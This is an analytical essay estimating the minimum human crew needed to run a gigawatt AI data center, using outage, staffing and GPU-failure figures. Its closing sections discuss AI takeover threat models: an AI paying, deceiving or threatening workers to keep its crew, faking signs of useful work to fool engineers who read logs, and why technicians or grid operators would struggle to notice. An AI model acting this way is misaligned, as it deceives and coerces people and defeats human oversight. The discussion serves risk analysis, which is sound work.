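Telecom companies have left equipment unattended for decades. Light fades as it travels along a fiber, so long routes have an amplifier hut every 50 to 60 miles. Meta describes a typical hut as a small building, often in a remote place, with batteries, a diesel generator and wall-mounted air conditioning. Nobody works in these huts, even though a failure at one takes down the whole route between two cities.

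The huts can run unstaffed partly because they produce little heat. The design Meta is working on has 24 racks of about 2 kW each, or about 48 kW in all, while a single AI rack draws 130 kW. Meta also plans to let the huts run at over 35°C, since there are no staff to keep comfortable and most of the equipment can work continuously at 40°C. An AI rack that loses its coolant doesn't have that margin. A technician still drives out to a hut when something breaks.

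The same goes for many "lights-out" data centers, a term that should mean a building that runs in the dark with nobody inside. TechTarget notes that some managers use it for sites that are empty only at night or on weekends, and that others rely on occasional repair visits. Van Loo's example of a site with guards and a technician two or three days a week is similar.

Operators are moving cautiously toward the stricter meaning. Uptime Institute's *AI and cooling* (2025) reports that cooling is the furthest along and that the remaining obstacle is trust. Uptime's certificate for well-run sites is also an obstacle because it requires qualified staff on every shift, according to Mission Critical's *Minimizing critical facility risk during COVID-19 pandemic part 2*.

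### The 2020 lockdowns

The pandemic forced hundreds of full-size data centers to cut their crews at about the same time. *Post-pandemic data centers* (Lawrence, 2020) reports that operators split staff into teams that never met, sent home anyone who could work remotely, and allowed only essential work on site. Almost all delayed maintenance and postponed major projects. In April 2020, a third of operators called reduced on-site staffing their biggest risk.

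Little went wrong at data centers during the Covid-19 pandemic. About one in 20 had a pandemic-related outage in the first months, and a few shut down temporarily. 451 Research (2020) reviewed the earnings reports of seven large US operators, with about 8,500 MW between them, and found no disruption to their facilities. But that review came out in May, only about two months into the lockdowns, and listed companies tend to say little about bad news. DCD's *Covid-19 what worries data center management most* also reported few serious incidents.

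The longer record from the pandemic is more convincing. Lawrence (2021), in *The pandemic's impact on digital infrastructure*, found that about 4 percent of 206 respondents had a COVID-related outage in the year to April 2021, even though operators had postponed scheduled maintenance "again and again". Total outages were no higher than in most years, and major outages in the news fell sharply.

This was partly because maintenance and upgrades themselves cause outages, and sites had postponed them. Business was also slower in sectors such as transportation, so fewer systems were under strain. Both effects are temporary. A site can benefit from postponing pump servicing for six months, but not for ten years.

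The sites also still had crews, though smaller ones. Most governments came to treat data center staff as key workers, who could travel to work when others couldn't. Outside specialists had more difficulty, and 68 percent of operators reported delays or disruption because people couldn't reach their sites. Seventy-nine percent had trouble with the supply of parts, and for nearly half of all respondents the trouble was moderate or major. Sites kept running anyway, presumably on spares and backup equipment.

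A frontier cluster could probably get through a similar period just as well. If the reference site stopped all compute tray repairs for three months, about 3 percent of its GPUs would be out of service at the end. Cooling is a bigger worry, because staff at the data centers of 2020 had much more time to respond to a cooling failure. An AI data center operator cutting its crew would have to keep the facilities technicians and send the hardware technicians home.

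### A design for orbit

Technicians can't drive to a data center in orbit, so designers have to plan every repair in advance. In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Slava Turyshev of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculates how much servicing a 1 MW data center in space would need. The design has ten 100 kW units and one spare, with its computers in 200 cartridges of 5 kW each that robots can swap.

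Turyshev's plan has robots carry out 323 to 349 planned replacements a year and respond to about 70 failures.

| Hardware | Planned replacement, years | Planned replacements a year | Failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cartridges | 4 | 50 | 24 |
| Storage modules | 5 | 140 | 21 |
| Transceivers and switches | 6 to 7 | 70 to 75 | 13 |
| Power converters and distribution | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| Batteries | 6 | 3 to 4 | 1 |
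| Pumps, valves and controllers | 10 | 30 to 35 | 3 |
| Communications, flight controls and robots | 8 to 10 | 5 to 10 | 3 |
| Solar panels and radiators | 10 to 15 | 5 to 15 | 1 |
| Total | | 323 to 349 | 70 |

The planned figure assumes that each of the 200 cartridges lasts four years, so robots must replace 50 a year. Turyshev chose four years mostly because newer chips would make the old ones uneconomic, rather than because they would have worn out. Over half of the planned work is replacing computers and storage in this way, and an operator who only wanted to keep the existing machines running could skip it for years. Skipping the battery and pump replacements would be riskier because those parts wear out.

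Turyshev also assumed the failure rates, because nobody has run a data center like this. He gave each part a rate as a "design input" for engineers to test, and he estimates that the true rate for compute cartridges could differ by a factor of two to four.

For cartridges he assumes a rate of 12 percent a year. The reference site's working figure of 3 repairs per 100 GPUs a year gives the same rate for a tray of four GPUs. This agreement is only weak support, because both numbers are partly guesses and hardware in orbit is also exposed to radiation and launch vibration.

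Even with robots doing all the routine work, Turyshev estimates that a 1,000 MW site in orbit would need 14 to 60 technicians, most likely 20 to 25. They would spend most of their time on planned visits to clear backlogs and install upgrades, and the rest on jobs the robots could not finish. The estimate assumes that robots fail to finish only about one job in 1,000. If they failed on one in 50, the same calculation would give about 80 technicians. To be reasonably sure that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

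Turyshev's robots wouldn't suit a frontier cluster on the ground, because he designed the hardware around them and existing AI racks were designed for human hands. His use of spare capacity would still help. If one of the ten units fails every five years and a replacement takes 180 days to arrive, the site loses about 1 percent of its computing on average. If a spare unit can take over within a day, the loss falls below 0.01 percent, even though the replacement still takes 180 days.

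### How fast the GPUs would go

Suppose everyone leaves the reference site permanently, but power, cooling and remote operation continue. If a fixed fraction *r* of the remaining GPUs is lost each year, the share still working after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*.

| Loss per year | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 percent, as for Natick's servers | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% | over 200 years |
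| 4 percent | 98% | 96% | 92% | 82% | 17 years |
| 12 percent | 94% | 88% | 77% | 53% | 5 years |
| 40 percent | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 16 months |

The last three rows correspond to 1, 3 and 10 repairs per 100 GPUs a year, with each fault disabling a tray of four. The middle of these is the most likely, but it may be too pessimistic. Nobody is there to pull the tray out, so if the other three GPUs can keep running, the loss is closer to 3 percent. In the long run all the rows are too optimistic, because wear eventually raises the failure rate.

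At 12 percent a year, the site would lose about a quarter of its total computing over five years, on equipment that cost $26 billion. Owners pay for repairs to limit that loss, but it is gradual enough that the site doesn't need repairs to keep running from month to month.

Usable computing would fall faster than the number of working GPUs. After a year at a 12 percent failure rate, about one rack in ten would still have all 18 of its compute trays. About 63 percent of racks would have at least 16, enough for a job set up to use 64 GPUs per rack. Such a job could use 56 percent of the site's original GPUs, although 88 percent would still work. Software that could use racks with any number of trays would recover most of the difference.

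Switch trays make this worse. Each rack has nine, so if 1 percent of switch trays fail each year, about 9 percent of racks will have a failed one after a year. If a rack can't run without all nine, one failure idles all 72 of its GPUs, and the site would lose nearly as many GPUs to switch tray failures as to faults in the compute trays. A rack that can run with a failed switch tray would only slow down.

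A cooling loop failure can disable far more hardware. Suppose a loop serves 100 racks and needs three of its four pumps. At Turyshev's assumed failure rate of 4 percent a year per pump, about 1 percent of such loops would have stopped after one year without repairs, and 16 percent after five. Each stopped loop would idle 7,200 working GPUs. A staffed site would hardly ever lose a loop this way, because someone would replace the first dead pump before another failed.

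This still assumes that pumps fail independently. A leak in a loop without isolation valves can drain the whole loop, and a bad software update can stop every pump that runs it.

### What in the building would fail first

Building failures are likely to stop the cluster before computer failures do. The table lists the main things that need attention, roughly in order of urgency. Times without a named source are rough estimates that depend on local dust, water and weather.

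| Item | What happens if nobody comes | Time available or service interval |
|---|---|---|
| Breakers and chillers | A fault trips them, and some stay off | Minutes until the computers have to shut down |
| Generator fuel | Tanks run dry in a long grid failure | Probably a few days at most |
| Leaks | Coolant drains until the pumps stop | SpaceXAI asks for daily inspections of its plant |
| Water treatment in open cooling towers | Scale, corrosion and microbes build up | Probably weeks |
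| Filters | Dirt blocks the flow of air or coolant | Probably months |
| Water treatment in sealed loops | Corrosion slowly fouls the narrow channels | Over six years for Microsoft's Fairwater site, if the chemistry holds |
| Batteries | They hold less and less charge | Six years in Turyshev's design |
| Pumps and valves | Seals and bearings wear out | Ten years in Turyshev's design |

This list depends heavily on the site's design. A site with sealed loops and dry coolers, which pass heat to the air without evaporating water, has no cooling towers to treat. A site on a reliable grid may never need its generators. A site that does need them can't store much fuel relative to what it burns. A diesel generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours per liter, so a site drawing a total of 1,200 MW would burn about 7 million liters a day, or 200 tanker truckloads.

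It is harder to design a site that doesn't need people to reset tripped equipment. If nobody had been there during the Sydney outage, the 13 chillers that needed a manual restart would have stayed off. The computers would have to shut themselves down within seconds, since Turyshev calculates that a 5 kW cartridge weighing 25 kg heats up by 25°C in about a minute once its coolant stops. They would then sit idle until someone came.

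How long an abandoned cluster keeps running depends on how often the whole site stops. In the Uptime survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 47 percent of respondents had an outage in the past three years, which works out to about one every five years. An unattended site that averaged one site-wide stoppage every five years would have an 82 percent chance of still running after one year and a 37 percent chance after five.

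That is probably too optimistic. Many outages in the survey affected only part of a site, but staff also catch many small faults before they become outages, and without staff even a tripped breaker could shut the site down for good. One stoppage a year seems a more reasonable guess. At that rate, the chance of still running would be 61 percent after six months and 37 percent after a year. Only about 12 percent of the GPUs would have failed after a year.

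A campus with separate power and cooling for each of its eight buildings would do better. If the buildings failed independently at that rate, the chance of at least one still running after a year would be 97 percent, though on average only three would still be running. A grid failure could still stop all eight at once.

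## How few people could keep a frontier cluster running

A crew of 100 to 280 people could probably keep the 1,000 MW reference site at normal output, although its operator would plan for about 1,000. With 40 to 130 people, the site could keep most of its GPUs working for a year. With 25 to 85, it could keep power and cooling running while failed machines stayed off. Nobody has reported running a gigawatt site with so few people, so these figures rest on assumptions, especially about how many operators must be on site at night.

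The figures also leave out everyone off-site who supplies electricity, spare parts and chips. Those people matter a great deal to the argument that AI systems depend on human labor.

### Which repairs to drop first

A short-handed crew should start with the repairs that return the most GPUs to service per hour of work. The table uses the same repair times as the estimate of the full workload.

| Repair | GPUs out of service until it's done | Person-hours | GPUs restored per hour |
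|---|---|---|---|
| Switch tray | 72 | 4 | 18 |
| Rack cooling part or leak | 72 | 8 | 9 |
| Link to a server | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Compute tray | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Link between switches | Close to none | 1 | Close to none |
| Power supply | None, until several have failed | 0.5 | None at first |

A bad server link counts as the loss of four GPUs because monitoring software takes the whole tray out of service. A failed link between switches can wait for repair if the network can route around it, and a failed power supply can wait because a rack needs only half of its power shelves.

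Compute trays take more than half of all repair hours but rank low on the list. A crew that repaired only switch trays, rack cooling and server links would work about 22,400 hours a year, a quarter of the full workload. It would leave every failed compute tray in place, and about 88 percent of the site's GPUs would still be in service after a year.

The working GPUs would be unevenly spread across racks, so a job that needs 64 in every rack could use only 56 percent of the original total. Technicians could fix this without new parts by moving good trays out of the worst racks and into racks that are missing them. About 4,400 moves would give nearly every rack 16 working trays and raise the usable share to 88 percent. At six hours of labor per move, this would take 27,000 person-hours, a little over half the time needed to repair every tray. Software that could use racks with any number of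 working trays would make the moves unnecessary.

### Three possible crews

The next table adds repair labor to the posts that someone must fill at all hours. It assumes eight buildings, grid power, 4.9 employees per post, and the middle failure rates from the workload estimate. Each technician spends all 1,800 working hours a year on repairs in the low cases and 1,200 of them in the high cases. The high case for reduced output also includes moving trays between racks.

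| | Normal output | Reduced output | Building only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room operators, at all hours | 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Facilities operators, at all hours | 4 to 16 | 2 to 8 | 2 to 8 |
| High-voltage electricians, at all hours | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hardware technicians, at all hours | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Guards, at all hours | 2 to 8 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| Total posts | 8 to 30 | 4 to 14 | 4 to 13 |
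| Employees needed to fill the posts | 39 to 147 | 20 to 69 | 20 to 64 |
| Computer and network repairs | 50 to 75 | 12 to 41 | 0 |
| Daytime maintenance of power and cooling | 8 to 40 | 4 to 16 | 4 to 16 |
| Managers, controls engineers, parts handlers | 6 to 20 | 3 to 8 | 2 to 4 |
| **Total employees** | **103 to 282** | **39 to 134** | **26 to 84** |
| GPUs working after one year | Over 99 percent | About 88 percent | About two-thirds |

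The numbers of posts are judgments. For normal output, they range from one facilities operator for every two buildings to two in each building. A site that accepts reduced output can manage with fewer operators because it can tolerate losing a building for some hours. The low cases rely on contractors for high-voltage repairs and on the manufacturer for serious chiller faults, and the table doesn't count those people. A site with its own gas turbines would need perhaps ten more employees to keep two plant operators on duty.

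In the building-only case, about a third of the GPUs would be out of service after a year, because nobody would replace switch trays or clean links either. The true share would probably be a little lower, since some flapping links recover on their own.

Microsoft's Sydney outage is a useful check on the low staffing figures, since a crew of three couldn't restart the chillers in time to save two data halls. The smallest crew in the table has two facilities operators for a gigawatt campus with much hotter racks. A site with that crew would have to accept losing halls in the same way unless its chillers restarted automatically.

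The estimates are also far below the 500 to 1,400 people that companies' forecasts imply for a site of this size. Installing new equipment accounts for part of the gap. If the site brings in 30 to 50 new racks a week and each takes 40 person-hours to install and test, that work requires another 35 to 58 people. Most of the rest are probably extra staff kept on to prevent costly downtime, and some forecasts may be too high.

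### Which assumptions matter most

Starting from the low case for normal output, with 103 employees, each change below adds the number of people shown.

| Change | People added |
|---|---|
| Ten tray repairs per 100 GPUs a year instead of three | 64 |
| Two facilities operators in each building instead of one for every two | 59 |
| Five maintenance workers per building instead of one | 32 |
| Eight guard posts instead of two | 29 |
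| 1,200 repair hours per technician instead of 1,800 | 25 |
| 5.2 employees per post instead of 4.9 | 2 |

The crew size needed for normal output depends most on how often compute trays fail, closely followed by the number of facilities operators. If the aim is only to keep the building running, failure rates no longer affect crew size. About three-quarters of that crew fill round-the-clock posts, so its size depends mainly on how many buildings one operator can look after.

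A real site's layout could easily change the minimum crew. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes a campus in New Albany, Ohio, with 471 MW of IT power, which should reach 1,022 MW in the third quarter of 2028. Its computers are spread across weatherproof tents, colocation buildings and conventional data centers. A crew there would have to travel farther and understand more kinds of equipment than one at a site with eight identical halls, so the minimum is probably nearer the high figures.

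### A month, a year and three years

For a month, the crew could be much smaller. Two people working 12-hour shifts every day can fill one post, so eight people living on site could fill all four posts in the smallest building-only crew. Each would work 84 hours a week, and nobody could replace anyone who fell ill. The site would lose about 3 percent of its GPUs during the month.

The crew sizes in the main table assume a one-year run, which is long enough for people to need days off and for the plant to need servicing. Over three years, the smaller crews would struggle. Without tray repairs, 68 percent of the GPUs would still work at the end, and with no computer repairs, fewer than a third would. Pumps and batteries would begin to wear out. If 15 percent of a 26-person crew left each year, the site would have to hire and train about four replacements annually, and one of the people who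 left might be the only person who understood the cooling controls.

Normal output depends on deliveries of spare parts as well as on people. A stock of 370 spare compute trays would last eight days if every repair needed a new tray, or about a month if a quarter of repairs did. After that, a crew of any size would have to let output fall or move trays between racks.

### The argument that an AI would doom itself

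Some people see this dependence as a reason to worry less about AI killing everyone. The research group AI Impacts published the argument in a 2023 blog post, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*. TAI stands for transformative AI, AI powerful enough to change the world on a very large scale.

The post responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to a moment when "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". AI Impacts points out that both sides can lose a conflict. An AI that killed everyone would also kill the people who keep it running. Computers need electricity from a grid that people operate, and the grid has many parts that break. GPUs last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with a few key companies at each step and a lot of know-how that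 exists only in engineers' heads.

AI Impacts then answers four objections:

- The AI might work out how to do everything itself. It couldn't be sure of that without practice, so killing everyone first would be a reckless gamble with its own future.
- It might practice first. People would find it much easier to notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own grid than to notice that it was lying about its goals.
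- It might enslave or persuade the people it needs. That would mean winning over a large number of specialists spread around the world, which is harder than persuading a small group it had chosen.
- It might not care about surviving. But the usual reason to expect an AI to seize power is that it has long-term goals, and it can't pursue those if it stops running.

AI Impacts accepts that an AI might destroy itself along with everyone else, as some human murderers do. It claims only that this would be a poor way to gain lasting power.

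The argument is convincing against one scenario, in which everyone suddenly dies while today's economy is still intact. Even the crew for the building alone has at least 26 people, and the grid would probably fail before the data center did.

Readers who replied to the post mostly disputed the assumption that the AI would act that early. One wrote that an AI able to kill everybody at once could also foresee the problem and would have secured its independence beforehand. Another suggested that it might simplify chip manufacturing, or have enough automated industry to give it years to learn the remaining repairs. The same reader expected that the easiest way for an AI to become independent would involve keeping some people around, possibly for generations.

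A reader on AI Impacts' site objected that the post overlooks obvious ways around the difficulties, and that the useful question is how long an AI would need people. The decline estimates for the reference site partly answer this question. If someone or something kept the power and cooling going but repaired no computers, half of the GPUs would be out of service in under two years. With repairs to everything except the compute trays, half would still work after about five years. An AI would therefore have at least a year or two to solve the chip problem, and longer if it could get repairs done, but it would have almost no time to solve the grid problem.

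According to The Spectator, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first and might have to manipulate them.

### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, wants to forecast when AI will stop depending on humans. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes as a milestone a population of AI systems that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

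This sets a very high bar. In the version of the essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra explains that the AIs would first have to maintain the power plants, buildings and chips they run on, probably with many robots. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centers and power stations. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that building the Abilene campus alone requires a few thousand construction workers for around two years.

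Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. That depends on how widely companies use AI as well as on what it can do. If people still maintained the power plants and then died, AIs capable of doing that work might be unable to build robots quickly enough to take over. She expects the need for wide adoption to cause little delay, because AI companies and chipmakers have strong reasons to automate their own work.

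In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI will stop needing humans. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, sees less than a 10 percent chance that it happens within 20 years. His median is 50 years, with a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are limited more by their software than their hardware, so progress in AI could make existing designs useful fairly quickly. Lee thinks that robot hands are still far behind human ones and that durability is a separate problem, since a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor isn't worth buying. He cites Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier but still haven't.

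The evidence on production supports both of them a little. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that humanoid output is growing faster than that of many products at a similar stage, but from a very small base. Most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, because few of the robots can do much useful work. In data centers, Meta's cabling robots were still slow and supervised after more than a year of trials. This fits Lee's view, though a year of trials is weak evidence about what robots will do in ten years.

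A later Planned Obsolescence essay by Cotra divides the path into three stages. "Adequacy" comes when an industry could produce anything at all without people, however badly. "Parity" comes when removing the AIs would slow the industry more than removing the people. "Supremacy" comes when removing the people would raise output. She applies these stages separately to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, chip factories, power plants and the rest of the physical supply chain. She thinks research is close to adequacy or may already have reached it, and expects production to follow later, once AIs can learn physical skills quickly and there are enough robots.

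A data center fits this scale awkwardly. If every worker left the reference site, its output would be unchanged on the first day and might fall very little for months, until a tripped breaker or chiller stopped it. During that time, the equipment would be deteriorating from the good condition workers had left it in, so months of continued running wouldn't show that the site had reached adequacy.

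### A thousand people or tens of millions

Cotra also describes a weaker milestone that is more relevant to crew size. She imagines a population of AIs that needs only a thousand people to do unskilled physical work, wearing head cameras and taking direction from the AI through earpieces. Millions of robots would do most of the other work.

A thousand people could run 12 to 38 gigawatt-scale sites at the reference site's building-only staffing, or about four to ten at normal output. Data center crews are therefore small enough to fit within Cotra's milestone, at least for a few very large sites. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* gives a rough idea of how many AIs such sites might run. It estimated that OpenAI's computing power, using GPT-5, could do the work of about 7 million people. The estimate is extremely uncertain, and newer models have overtaken GPT-5, but it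 suggests that one technician could look after the hardware for thousands of digital workers.

Lee doubts that a thousand people would be enough. He thinks an AI could direct willing people in this way a decade or more before robots can do everything, but that it would need tens of millions of people. Robots might do 99 percent of the work in mining, logging or stringing cables, but the last 1 percent is scattered all over the world, so somebody would still have to be on site, for example at a mine in Chile that supplies a resource.

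Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. No such count exists, so she calls for someone to map the whole supply chain and count them. By a rough comparison, few of them work on site. At one worker per megawatt, all US data centers in 2025 would have employed about 47,000 people, less than half a percent of ten million.

The number matters to Cotra because it affects how easily an AI could coerce the people it needs. An AI that needs a few hundred people might get by with a small group of willing helpers or people acting under threat, while one that needs a million has to keep a large part of society working.

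### How an AI could keep its crew

The simplest way to keep a data center crew working is to keep paying it. The technicians at the reference site already maintain machines without deciding what the machines compute. If an AI gained control of those machines and the wages kept arriving, the crew might have no reason to stop working, or even to suspect that anything had changed.

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* suggests several ways an AI could get this kind of help. It could earn money, then use deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later to recruit human allies who would rent servers and property for it. The human-owned property would look legal, so the authorities would find the danger hard to spot. The AI could also stay on a company's own servers while faking the signs that it was doing useful work.

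Money wouldn't be much of an obstacle. Paying each member of a building-only crew $1 million would cost $26 million to $84 million, about as much as the reference site's equipment costs over one and a half to five days.

It is harder to say whether persuasion would work. In a 2002 experiment by Yudkowsky, described in The Spectator, a person playing an AI had two hours to persuade a gatekeeper to release it. At least two gatekeepers released it, although they knew the "AI" was dangerous and it had nothing to offer them. The experiment was a game with a handful of volunteers, so it shows that people can be persuaded but not how often.

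An AI might also need less skill from its crew than an operator does now. Diagnostic software already tells technicians at Google what to replace, and Meta may be moving toward a similar system. If the software is good enough, an AI that lost its experienced technicians could replace them with people who had never worked in a data center. These new workers could take over reseating cables much more easily than rebuilding switchgear, where a mistake in following instructions can kill them.

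Robots would reduce the crew further, but not by much in the near term. In the optimistic case for the reference site, robots that handled both links and trays eliminated 26 jobs. The operators and guards on the night shift would remain, and they make up most of the smallest crew.

### The people outside the fence

The site also depends on people its owner doesn't employ, even if these replies make the on-site crew look easy to keep. It needs constant electricity. If the grid failed and the site had diesel generators for its full load, it would burn about 200 tanker truckloads of diesel a day. At two trips per driver, that would take 100 drivers every day, more than the whole building-only crew. The refinery, roads and trucks would need their own workers.

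Spare parts run out next, within weeks if the site has to stay at normal output. The site can go longer without new chips, but they are the hardest to replace. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know undocumented details about particular machines.

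Cotra answers that companies will train AI on that knowledge before any crisis, because chip factories can't keep up with demand and automating them would be profitable. Cotra adds that a sufficiently capable AI could also learn by experiment, doing the job badly at first. Lee agrees that companies will try, but he is less sure that the factory workers' routine tasks limit production, since much of that work is already automatic and the remaining people are there to step in when something goes wrong.

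This is a strong reply to the idea that an AI could kill everyone and survive with a few dozen captive technicians, but it is much weaker against an AI that leaves the economy running. Such an AI could buy electricity, trucks and chips as companies do now, and the workers supplying them wouldn't need to know who the customer was. Employers depend on workers who don't usually run the company, and Cotra thinks it is plausible that AIs could take and keep control of the world while still depending on people for important physical work.

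### Could technicians act as a check?

Unlike most people, a technician who believed that an AI was out of control could, with the right access, open a breaker and padlock it so that no software could close it again. The whole crew could shut down the site in minutes if they agreed to.

Refusing to work would stop an AI much more slowly than switching it off. An abandoned site that stops about once a year has roughly a 60 percent chance of still running after six months. If only the hardware technicians went on strike, the site would lose a few percent of its GPUs in the first month. A crew that wanted to stop an AI quickly would therefore have to switch it off, which their employer would probably treat as sabotage.

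The bigger difficulty is knowing when to act. A technician sees warning lights, serial numbers and repair tickets, and a facilities operator sees temperatures and power use, but neither can see what the GPUs are computing. Power draw might jump when thousands of GPUs start or stop a training job together, but an approved job and an unapproved one would look the same. An AI that faked its outward work, as in a scenario from Cold Takes, would mainly need to fool the engineers who read the logs, because the technicians who swap the trays never see them.

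Technicians might notice oddities such as racks that draw power though the records list them as empty, or equipment that arrives without an order. But shifts and contracts split these observations among different people and companies. Nearly five employees share each post, so each is present for only about a fifth of the hours. Contractors may make up half the workforce, and one who saw something strange would probably report it to a supervisor at another company.

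A smaller crew is easier to control, because an AI, or a company that wanted no interference, would have fewer people to pay, vet or replace. But any one of them could still cut power by opening a breaker. A crew of 26 acts as a check only if at least one of them is suspicious, has access to the right equipment and is willing to risk a job. The same access would let one angry or mistaken employee stop a site whose equipment costs $740,000 an hour, so operators have good reason to restrict that access.

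Unions could help workers act together across several sites, but the best-organized workers are in construction. Bomey (2026), in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, reports that unions welcome the building work but fear that AI will replace other jobs. Construction unions also have a lot of work to lose. *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (Labor Notes, 2026) cites an apprentice in Columbus, Ohio, who said that data centers make up 60 percent of the work of her local branch of the electricians' union. If construction workers refused to build data centers, new halls would not open, but the existing ones would keep running.

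Permanent technicians may have less bargaining power as robots improve. According to Novara Media, a person familiar with staff group chats at Meta's Altoona site told Wired that workers there believed they were "all going to be gone in a few years anyway". People who expect to lose their jobs might be more willing to speak up, or they might leave.

Some people outside the site, such as grid operators, could be a better check. A grid operator can disconnect a campus at its substation without entering the building or working for its owner. That wouldn't stop a campus with its own turbines, and one disconnection would do little if the AI could move its work to another site. The grid operator would also know even less than the technicians about what the computers were doing. Either group would need someone who can inspect the computing to tell them when to act, through a channel the AI doesn't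 control.
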